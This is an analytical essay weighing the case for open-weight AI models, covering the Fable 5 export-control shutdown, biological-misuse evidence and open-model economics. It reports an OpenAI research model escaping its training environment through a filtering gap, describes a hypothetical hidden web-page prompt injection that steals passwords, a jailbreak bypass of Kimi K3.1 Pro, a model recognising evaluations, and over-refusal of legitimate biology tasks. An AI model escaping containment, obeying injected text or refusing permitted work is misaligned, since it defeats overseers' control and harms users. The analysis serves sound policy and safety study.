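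An outside audit fits these failures better. Preparing for one brought the fourth incident to light, and reviewers with internal documents noticed what the public could not. The signatories can fairly reply that such audits happen on the developer's terms. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, although it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. The reviewers could still publish their main conclusions, including unwelcome ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models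 was low, but adds that the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

So readers have to take much of what METR reports on trust, and METR depends on the company for access. The remedy is audits and incident reports that a developer can't refuse or edit at will. OpenAI, which signed the letter, concedes that frontier labs "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks and asks for democratically accountable standards. A government could impose such rules on closed developers without anyone publishing weights.

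### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

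The order didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's briefing, calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned clients to look beyond direct users of Claude, because sales platforms and programming tools may send requests to a model automatically and stop working when it becomes unavailable.

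On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a Commerce Department letter quoted by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to watch for and deal with security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

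The Amazon bypass caused all this. Anthropic objected that other models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same things, and that defenders used this ability every day. The company wrote that applying such a standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a marginal-risk argument with other available models as the baseline. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* points out that it closely resembles the case for open weights in the letter that Anthropic declined to sign six weeks later. About 100 security leaders had also protested that the order took the best models away from defenders.

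The resemblance is real, but Anthropic's two positions are consistent. In June it asked to keep selling access to a model it could still monitor and patch, and it did patch the model. It also accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. Still, Anthropic's argument that an ability is already widely available counts in favour of an open release as much as a closed one.

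### More suppliers, or open weights

The shutdown is a clear example of a single point of failure: one letter to one company removed a model from a worldwide market in an evening. The obvious remedy is a second supplier. Suppose each supplier is unavailable on 5 per cent of days, which is about what an 18-day shutdown comes to over a year. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable on

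0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent of days,

which is less than one day a year. Both suppliers can be closed. In June a customer who lost Fable 5 could turn to Claude Opus 4.8 or to GPT-5.5, and neither was as good, but most work could presumably continue.

The calculation fails if the same event can stop every supplier. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. If one government can restrict all the American developers for the same five days, a customer who buys from ten of them still loses access for five days.

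Open weights help here because an order to the developer doesn't stop the copies that other companies are already running. GLM-5.2's Chinese developer launched it the day after the shutdown, citing the order as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. But a government can also forbid companies to use a model, and most would obey. Fear of such a ban prompted the letter.

Customers are protected because nobody can recall the weights, but the signatories list this same fact as a risk in step 4. The single point of failure in a closed model also makes it possible to control the model after release. If the Amazon researchers had found a universal jailbreak, the power to switch Fable 5 off in an evening would have been very welcome.

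OpenAI has used that power on itself. On 20 September, an internal research model found a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups and got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems told Beaumont. OpenAI could do both because the weights were still on its own computers.

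Central control depends on a working off switch, however, and TechSpot reports that OpenAI's failed during the escape. The company later had its strongest models attack its new containment, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that they found new routes to the internet, among other things. By November, a central system could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

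### One flaw in two models

Open weights can concentrate risk too. If twelve companies sell medical chatbots fine-tuned from the same open-weight model, a hospital's choice of supplier doesn't change which model it depends on. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's behaviour in a narrow area, so a flaw elsewhere may survive in all twelve products, and an attacker can look for it in the original, which is free to download. The Shellshock bug did similar damage in open-source software because so many servers ran the same program. Counting companies therefore overstates the variety that open weights provide. Closed developers can also share weak points. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner.

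Suppose researchers find that a phrase hidden in a web page makes either of two equally capable models send the user's passwords to whoever wrote the page. One model is closed and has a hundred million users, and the other is open-weight, with a million copies in use.

All hundred million users of the closed model are exposed at once, and only its developer can fix it. If the developer blocks the phrase within a day, the total exposure is 100 million user-days, with almost no exposure afterwards. If the developer takes eleven months to notice, as with Anthropic's classifier gap, the total is about 33 billion user-days.

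Anyone can write a fix for the open model, even if its developer no longer exists, but the holder of each copy has to install it. Suppose they fix half the remaining copies every 30 days. About 16,000 are still vulnerable after six months, and the total exposure is

1,000,000 × 30 / ln 2 ≈ 43 million copy-days.

With one user per copy, this is less than half the closed model's total in the good case. With a hundred users per copy, it is 4.3 billion user-days, which is far more than the total for a closed developer that acts promptly but far less than the total for one that notices nothing for eleven months.

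If the phrase instead made either model help plan an attack on a power grid, the closed developer could block it for everyone and ban the people who used it. A government could order hosting companies to stop offering the open model, which would affect many users of a model as large as Kimi K3. But a person who holds a copy and wants to attack a power grid would not install the fix. If one holder in a thousand had that aim, a thousand copies would keep the flaw for as long as their owners wanted.

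Only one of the signatories' three arguments, the one about single points of failure, supports publishing weights, and it supports doing so to provide a dependable backup. The backup only has to keep a hospital or a security team working until the better model is available again, so it can be months behind the frontier, as GLM-5.2 was. In an ordinary outage at one company, a second closed supplier works nearly as well. The argument about hidden failures supports compulsory outside audits, and the one about breaches supports stronger security.

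## Biological misuse, which the letter does not discuss

The signatories' security arguments are about software. In the text Nvidia published, the attackers are "cybersecurity attackers", and defenders find and fix weaknesses. That reasoning already works badly for organisations that are slow to install fixes, and it works even worse in biology, where the equivalent of a fix is a vaccine or treatment that may take years to reach most of the people who need it.

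### How long a defence takes

A software maker can write a fix in hours and send it to every customer at almost no cost per copy. A vaccine against a new virus has to be designed, tested on people, manufactured in enormous quantities and delivered. Scientists in China published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. American regulators authorised that vaccine in December, after a trial with about 30,000 volunteers. At the end of 2021, about half the world's population was still not fully vaccinated. Masks and gloves need no clinical trials, but hospitals ran short of them for months because factories couldn't increase production quickly enough.

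AI helps most with vaccine design, which was already the fastest stage. In a made-up example, a vaccine takes 10 days to design, 200 to test, and 300 to make and deliver, or 510 in all. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls to 501 days. If it also halves the testing time, the total is still 401 days.

An attacker skips most of these stages, because a contagious disease spreads without a supply chain and a weapon doesn't need to be tested for side effects. The same model could therefore greatly shorten an attacker's work while barely shortening a defender's. Slow patching causes a similar problem in cybersecurity, but an organisation in a hurry can install a patch in a day.

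### Amodei's argument

In the reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei gave biology as his example of why broad access might help attackers more than defenders. His argument has three stated premises and one that he leaves implicit:

1. A sufficiently capable model could quickly turn a virus that can cause a pandemic into a weapon.
2. The materials for doing so are widely available.
3. Defence against such a virus takes years, even in the best case.
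4. Someone with access to the model would try, and nobody could prevent it by controlling the model.

If all four are true, releasing the weights of such a model would favour attackers. The claim about defence is the best supported. Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for Covid vaccines. It delivered its first doses in under a year, so "multi-year" is right only if it includes the time needed to reach most people. The implicit premise is partly established, because both sides accept that a developer loses control of published weights. Testing a model cannot show whether anyone would attempt an attack.

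The claim about what a model could do is conditional. Amodei writes that sufficiently capable models "may be able to" do this, but he doesn't say that any existing model can, and nobody has publicly shown that one can. He also writes that broad access seems "at least as likely" to help attackers as defenders. The claim about materials is disputed, and whether it holds depends partly on how well suppliers control what they sell. Amodei concludes only that developers should test capable models, open and closed alike, before release.

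The argument doesn't need an attack to be likely. Suppose a release raises the yearly chance of a man-made pandemic by one in ten thousand, and that such a pandemic would kill ten million people. The expected harm is

10,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 1,000 deaths a year,

which the benefits of the release would have to outweigh. If the added chance is one in ten million, the expected harm is one death a year, and cheaper AI for hospitals could easily make up for it. Nobody has a good estimate of this probability, so people who agree about everything else can still reach opposite conclusions about (W).

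### The trial with 153 novices

Models do very well on written biology tests. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that they outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 before its release and found that it outscored every human expert who had taken the same test of practical virology.

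A person in a laboratory also needs manual skill and practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with the physical work. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The only virus they made was a kind that doctors use in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

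Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

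The trial is good evidence against AI having had a very large effect in 2025. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI and 12 per cent of those without would finish the core tasks, and both figures were much too high. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time.

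The trial's other limits mean the real risk could be lower or higher than its result suggests. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate, so a real attacker would face a harder job. But the models date from mid-2025, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also included only beginners. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists, who have less to learn and would notice more of a model's mistakes.

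### How developers rate their models

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. This doesn't mean the tests found that the models would give such help. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

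Anthropic uses two levels for chemical and biological ability. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it treated the model as CB-1 and judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The company also thought Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating, again with some uncertainty. The two ratings may not use quite the same definition, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a change to the threshold for novel weapons.

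An outside review by MCNAIR found that the September judgement depended mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance inadequate. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher level either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would warn of a sudden jump in ability.

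These ratings go further than the novice trial's results, as expected for models a year newer. They still don't establish Amodei's claim about pandemic viruses, because known weapons include chemical ones and biological ones, such as anthrax, that don't spread from person to person.

Because Reflection rated Beam against other open models, the same model could be CB-1 on Anthropic's scale and "Limited" on Reflection's.

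### What is known about open-weight models

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, is one of the few Chinese open-weight models with an independent safety evaluation that covers biology. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's dual-use abilities, which can be used for both research and weapons, were similar to those of leading closed models, and that it refused far fewer dangerous requests.

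Later tests of other models support the same conclusion. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were correct. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 open and closed models on questions written by biologists. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio adds that open models are only about four months behind closed ones in ability, so strong safeguards on closed models achieve little if an attacker can download a capable model that answers.

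One result in *RefusalBench*, another comparison, seems to contradict this. It lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 among the models that reliably refuse clearly dangerous requests, but it also found that the model refused 91 per cent of harmless ones. Some refusals of this kind may come from the hosting service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) found that Moonshot's own service returned empty answers to 93 per cent of the harmless questions in a biology test. Agarwal attributes this to a filter that Moonshot runs around the model and that anyone with the weights can leave out.

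There is little evidence about the biological risks of Kimi K3 itself. The assessment by UK AISI and CAISI covers only hacking, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent for biological weapons. Agarwal, working alone, reports that K3 scored about 89 per cent on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous biology. GPT-4o, a much older closed model, scored 85 per cent on the same questions, so the test gives little information about the newest models.

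LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* puts K3 at roughly the level of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary research tasks in drug development and biological data analysis. Anthropic said in February that it couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. If K3 is about as capable, the same doubt applies to a model that anyone can download. LatchBio also found that K3 referred to being evaluated in about 61 per cent of its runs, far more than any other model tested. A model that recognises a test may refuse more during it than in ordinary use.

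Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that K3's successor complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4 per cent when they used a simple bypass. They did not measure how useful this help would be to an attacker.

If open models stay four or five months behind, one will match Mythos 5 around the end of 2026. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 would be dangerous if well-resourced users had it without its safeguards, and users could remove any safeguards from an open-weight equivalent.

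### The sceptics' case

Sceptics point out that an attacker needs more than information. Laboratory work depends on skills that people learn by doing, and the novices in the trial mostly failed even with AI, a stocked laboratory and eight weeks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s but still failed to make an effective biological weapon. An attacker also has to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. Many companies that make DNA to order check both the sequence and the customer, and publishing a model's weights doesn't change those checks. Much of the relevant knowledge is already in textbooks and journals, so a model may add little to what a patient reader could find.

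An attacker's overall chance of success is the product of the chances of getting past each barrier. Suppose there are four barriers (knowledge, skill, materials and avoiding detection) and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance at each. The chance of passing all four is one in ten thousand. If a model raises the chance of getting past the knowledge barrier to one in two, the overall chance rises to five in ten thousand, which is five times as high but still small. But if nine attackers in ten would find the knowledge anyway, even a model that always supplied it would raise the overall chance by only a ninth.

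The sceptics' case depends heavily on AI lowering only the knowledge barrier. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph also lowers the skill barrier. The trial suggests that this effect was modest for beginners in 2025.

The barriers also protect least against people who have already passed most of them, such as a trained biologist with a laboratory, who has the skills and often a legitimate reason to order materials. After about 22 hours of conversation with GPT-5.5, SecureBio's experts thought that its tendency to withhold practical detail would limit novices, but that its high-level advice might still help experienced people. There are far fewer experienced people than novices, and very few of them want to cause a pandemic. That is some reassurance, but less if models can increasingly substitute for expertise.

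The sceptics are right that nobody has shown that an open-weight model made a biological attack possible. This is a stronger argument for releasing the models developers have already published than for releasing future ones.

### Whether the argument can be repaired

The signatories could apply their point about defenders to biology, because closed models do obstruct legitimate biologists. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) pairs routine research tasks with fictional ones that conceal a hazard. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, the 16 configurations tested refused between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine tasks, and many refused legitimate work at least as often as the concealed hazards. When SecureBio asked single questions instead of setting whole research tasks, almost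 every model answered almost every harmless question. Anthropic evidently thought its own filters were too strict. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, though it continued to block work in virology and toxicology.

A laboratory that runs an open-weight model avoids these refusals. But trusted access is a better alternative to open weights in biology than in cybersecurity. Nearly every organisation with a computer has to defend itself against hackers, and no developer could vet them all. Far fewer companies, universities and public laboratories produce vaccines and treatments, and a developer can identify most of them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research to apply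 for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Trusted access will still leave out some small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries, but developers who are willing to vet them can give them access without a public release.

The more promising fix is to publish a model without the dangerous knowledge, by filtering the training data or deleting a module before release. This suits biology better than hacking because the most dangerous biological knowledge is narrower and most users never need it. A hospital could summarise its records with such a model, and a start-up could build on it, without needing the missing virology. But the signatories would have to accept that their case for giving defenders comparable models doesn't extend to biology.

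Removing the knowledge may also not be enough. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn that AI programming agents could help people modify or build harmful versions of specialised biological AI tools. An agent could do some of that work using its programming skill, which no developer would want to remove. Before publishing the filtered model, a developer would therefore have to test it together with such tools and after hostile fine-tuning.

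Governments could also strengthen defences before an outbreak by stockpiling masks, improving ventilation and routinely monitoring wastewater. These measures work against many diseases, including ones nobody has identified yet. The more of this governments do, the less the outcome depends on how fast anyone can make a vaccine, and the safer it becomes to publish a capable model. The signatories do not ask policymakers for any of these measures.

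## The claim that open weights speed innovation and competition

(W) sets the benefits in steps 1 to 3 of the letter's argument against all these risks. There is good evidence on what people pay for open-weight models and how much they use them, but much less on Huang's claim that the models speed up innovation.

### Five ways it could work

Training is the expensive part of making a model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, put the investment in a frontier model at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A start-up building a tool to read insurance claims can't spend that much, but it can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on a few thousand claims. The start-up loses little money if the product fails, so more people can afford to try an idea.

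Companies also waste money when they use the best model for everything. For example, a company that asks a million questions a day, 95 per cent of them easy, would pay $10,000 a day to send them all to a frontier model at one cent each. Sending the easy ones to a small model at a tenth of a cent each would cut the bill to $1,450. But this doesn't require open weights, because closed developers sell small, cheap models too.

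Competition among hosts requires open weights, because only the developer and its licensed partners can sell access to a closed model. Once the weights are public, any company with suitable chips can run the model and sell access to it, so hosts have to compete on price, speed and reliability. Some hosts, such as Groq and Cerebras, design their own chips, so a customer who tries a new host may also be trying an alternative to Nvidia.

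The customer of an open-weight model can also change hosts and keep the model, with the instructions and fine-tuning that suit it. A customer who leaves a closed model has to adapt them to a different one. "People build a whole ecosystem around an existing closed model," Nagle told Eastwood in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* Moving between open-weight models takes just as much work, but nobody can force the customer to do it.

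The last benefit is control of one's own data. Even a company that rents an open-weight model can choose the host, so an American company can use a Chinese model without sending anything to China. Most of the usage figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter, which can't track models that companies run themselves, so those figures don't measure this benefit.

### The value of open-source software

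The signatories rely heavily on the history of open-source software. In a January 2024 working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*, economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated what companies would have to pay if open-source software didn't exist. They priced each program at the wages it would take to write it again. To find out how many companies use each one, they combined a census of open-source components in commercial software with data on the software behind companies' websites, as the Open Logistics Foundation explains.

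Writing every program once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a program had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion, and companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now, The Stack reported.

The larger figure is about 2,100 times the smaller one, and the difference comes entirely from the assumption about what companies would do instead. A thousand companies that need the same tool wouldn't each write their own. One would write it and sell it to others, and some would do without. So $8.8 trillion is better read as an upper limit on what the world would lose than as an estimate of it. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, called the paper "fundamentally flawed", though partly helpful, and noted that the Linux Foundation had sponsored it. The foundation later signed the letter.

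Neither figure shows whether free software makes companies more productive. Comparing companies that use it with companies that don't can mislead, because well-run companies may adopt it sooner. Nagle (2019), in *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity*, dealt with this partly by using instrumental variables. This method uses a factor that makes some companies more likely to adopt free software, for reasons unrelated to their productivity, and measures that factor's effect on their output. Nagle found a productivity gain in companies that already had complementary capabilities, but no measurable gain in the others.

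This is the closest thing to causal evidence for the letter's economic case, and it suggests that people who can build products with open-weight models would benefit first. The signatories want AI to reach "factories, hospitals, farms, classrooms, and main street businesses", but few farms employ anyone who could do much with model weights. If open-weight models work like open-source software, farms will benefit when someone sells them products built on those models.

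### What customers paid in 2025

Nagle and Yue used OpenRouter's records from May to September 2025 to study open-weight models directly. The platform handled just under one per cent of the market for model access. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the open models people used scored about 90 per cent as high as the closed ones. Open models took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks a year later.

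The records show some rivalry among hosts. Sixteen companies served DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft served GPT-5. Five services offered Claude Sonnet 4 at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation between the number of hosts and logged price was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in logged price. Small models are also cheap to run and easy to host, which would produce the same pattern without rivalry. When Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights, most of the first seven hosts charged Moonshot's price.

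Nagle and Yue think cheap open models probably hold down the price of closed ones too, but their data contain little evidence of this. Prices within each family of models barely changed during those five months.

Customers mostly chose closed models over cheaper open ones. Closed models took about 80 per cent of tokens and 96 per cent of revenue. In most comparisons that allowed for price and test scores, open models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than similar closed ones. Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where an open model was cheaper and scored higher than a closed one, and calculated what customers would have saved by switching. The median saving was about 70 per cent of all spending, or $24.8 billion a year when scaled up to an estimated market of $35.1 billion.

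Customers didn't save this money, and some had good reasons not to switch. Switching costs money, a test may not measure what a business cares about, and an established company is easier to hold responsible when something goes wrong. Nagle and Yue also estimated how much open models had saved people by calculating what their users would have spent on the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. Spending across the market would have risen by only 1.0 to 3.5 per cent, or $350 million to $1.23 billion, because many users of open models could have found a closed one that was cheap enough. On these figures, open weights saved customers much less in 2025 than the price gap suggests.

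### The change in 2026

Customers then shifted quickly to open-weight models. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that these models handled 31 per cent of the tokens on the platform in the first week of December 2025 and 78 per cent in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money, so a closed token cost about ten times as much as an open one on average. The number of companies hosting models rose from 78 to 131.

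Customers appear to send bulk work to cheap models and pay for expensive ones for tasks that justify the price, which fits the letter's advice to match the model to the job. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) likewise reports that non-Chinese models remain highly competitive when customers pay for high-value tasks.

It is harder to say how much open weights contributed to this. From early January to late November, the number of paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold while spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84 per cent. But over about the same period, AI agents' share of tokens rose from 19 to 79 per cent. Agents resend their earlier work to the model at every step, and a new input token costs nearly eight times as much as one the host has already processed and stored. The average price could therefore have fallen considerably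 even if no host had changed its prices. The models also improved, and some of the growth came from work that nobody would have given to a model a year earlier.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical either, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to compare models and switch between them. The 78 per cent is a share of one marketplace rather than of all AI use. The data leave out ChatGPT, companies that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud platform, and companies that run models on their own machines.

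To isolate the effect of open weights, an economist would need a case where their availability changed while everything else stayed the same. A ban on Chinese models that applied only to American companies would provide one. For now, the 2026 data show that customers want cheap open models and that many hosts are willing to serve them. They don't show how much more expensive AI would have become, or how much more slowly it would have advanced, without those models.

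### The models available in December 2026

Chinese developers led the market for open-weight models before Kimi K3. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported on 18 July that the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight and all Chinese. According to Yicai Global, six of the top nine models in the week ending 22 November were Chinese. Those six accounted for 111 trillion tokens, compared with 19 trillion for the three American models. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese.

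Western developers have published some strong models since the letter. The French company Mistral, one of the original signatories, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon, which signed by early August, released Ergo on 1 December. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on several tests of work by AI agents, scored as percentages.

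| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM 5.3 | Mistral Large 4 | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 70.0 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 57.8 | 68.5 | 69.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's own coding tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, leads the open models on all three public tests, and Ergo comes second. Ergo leads on Amazon's own tasks, drawn from its businesses. Amazon considers these the fairest test because it kept them out of Ergo's training data, but it also chose the tasks.

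The gap between open and closed models varies widely by test. On DeepSWE, which tests software engineering, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo beat both closed models. On Terminal-Bench Science, the best open model scores about half as high as the best closed one. Amazon left out Claude Fable 5.2, which is stronger than Opus 5.5. The finding that open models are 90 per cent as good came from an easier kind of test, so it isn't a reliable guide for customers with hard problems.

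### From innovation to American leadership

The letter's title refers to American leadership, which the signatories write will depend on "whether the United States builds a strong, open ecosystem" that reaches every sector. This could mean that American organisations use AI widely and well, in which case it hardly matters who trained the models. A factory in Ohio gets as much from DeepSeek's weights as from Amazon's, provided they work equally well and nobody has hidden anything in them. This reading supports not restricting Chinese models, which is perhaps why the signatories defined leadership so indirectly.

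Most people take leadership to mean that American developers are ahead of developers elsewhere. Open weights can speed up innovation everywhere without helping American developers stay ahead, because anyone in Shenzhen can download Ergo on the day Amazon releases it. An improvement that every country gets at once makes them all richer but doesn't change their ranking. The gap may even narrow if the leader publishes its best work and the followers build on it.

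So the signatories' argument also requires that openness bring the United States something it doesn't bring its rivals. The best candidate is influence. Nagle argues in Eastwood's article that countries without much money will turn to open models, and that if only China supplies them, American influence in the market may shrink. Developers who learn to build on one family of models will tend to stay with it. The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter is some evidence that giving models away attracts users quickly.

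But that evidence is about China's gain, which came more in users than in money. Yicai Global says Chinese developers are struggling to turn their lead in traffic into revenue. Meanwhile, American companies earn some money by hosting Chinese models and selling the chips they run on.

The argument also supports a different policy from the one in the letter. If the United States needs strong open models of its own, somebody has to train and publish them. Leaving Chinese models unrestricted doesn't achieve that by itself, and might make it harder because an American newcomer would have to compete with excellent free alternatives. The signatories' requests for cheaper computing power and shared datasets address this need more directly, though Ergo shows that an American company with enough money can get close to the best Chinese open models without either.

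### Who pays for the next model

The main economic objection to open weights is that they could reduce developers' incentive to invest in new models. A model costs far more to train than to copy. If competitors can offer an equivalent soon after it appears, the developer may never earn back the cost of training.

A developer might spend $1 billion on a model and earn $180 million a month from it above running costs. When an open model catches up, competition pushes the price down to running costs and those earnings stop. With the 27-week lag of early 2024, the developer earns about $1.12 billion and makes a small profit. With the 13-week lag of early 2025, it earns $540 million and loses almost half of what it spent.

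In practice, closed models keep earning money. They still take most of the spending on OpenRouter, where customers can switch models about as easily as they can anywhere. Customers evidently want the best model for hard tasks and pay for closed models on easier ones out of habit or caution. An article for Brookings, a think tank, argues that control over how people use a closed model gives its developer a strong incentive to keep investing, and that a healthy industry needs both closed and open models. The objection is therefore weaker than the arithmetic makes it look, but it gets stronger as the lag shrinks and customers move to open models.

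Competition can also increase investment. A developer whose lead lasts 13 weeks can't rely on one good model for a year, so it may spend more to stay ahead. The usage data don't show whether this effect outweighs the lost earnings. If open models mostly follow closed ones, they speed up the spread of innovations that other developers have paid for. That is valuable, but if the funding for those innovations stopped, there would eventually be fewer of them to spread.

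Open-weight models cost money to develop, and Nagle and Yue call their existence a puzzle for economic theory. Developers can fund them partly by reserving some commercial rights. Moonshot's licence, for example, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Some developers also make money from other parts of their business. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that customers can download Ergo and run it on their own hardware, or use it through Amazon's cloud. Its fastest version, at 2,200 tokens a second, runs on Amazon's own chips. Amazon can give away the weights and still profit if doing so brings in cloud customers.

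Sales of another product, such as chips, can pay for very good open-weight models, but only for as long as this suits the company. A developer that publishes weights to sell chips can stop once it sells enough chips without them. The weights it has already published will remain available, but they will fall further behind newer models every month.

### Distillation and Kimi K3

Distillation makes the investment problem worse because it lets a competitor use the developer's product to catch up. In its original form, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. These carry more information than the word the teacher picks. A customer of a closed service usually gets only the text, so the student learns from finished answers instead. The competitor writes many questions, collects the teacher's answers, discards the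 bad ones, and fine-tunes the student on the rest.

Training a model on a teacher's answers costs far less than training from scratch because the teacher's developer has already done the search for correct solutions. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts needs about 100 attempts to produce one correct solution to learn from, while a teacher that solves it half the time needs about two. Ten million answers of 3,000 tokens each come to 30 billion tokens, which would cost $1.5 million at Claude Fable 5's July price for output, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

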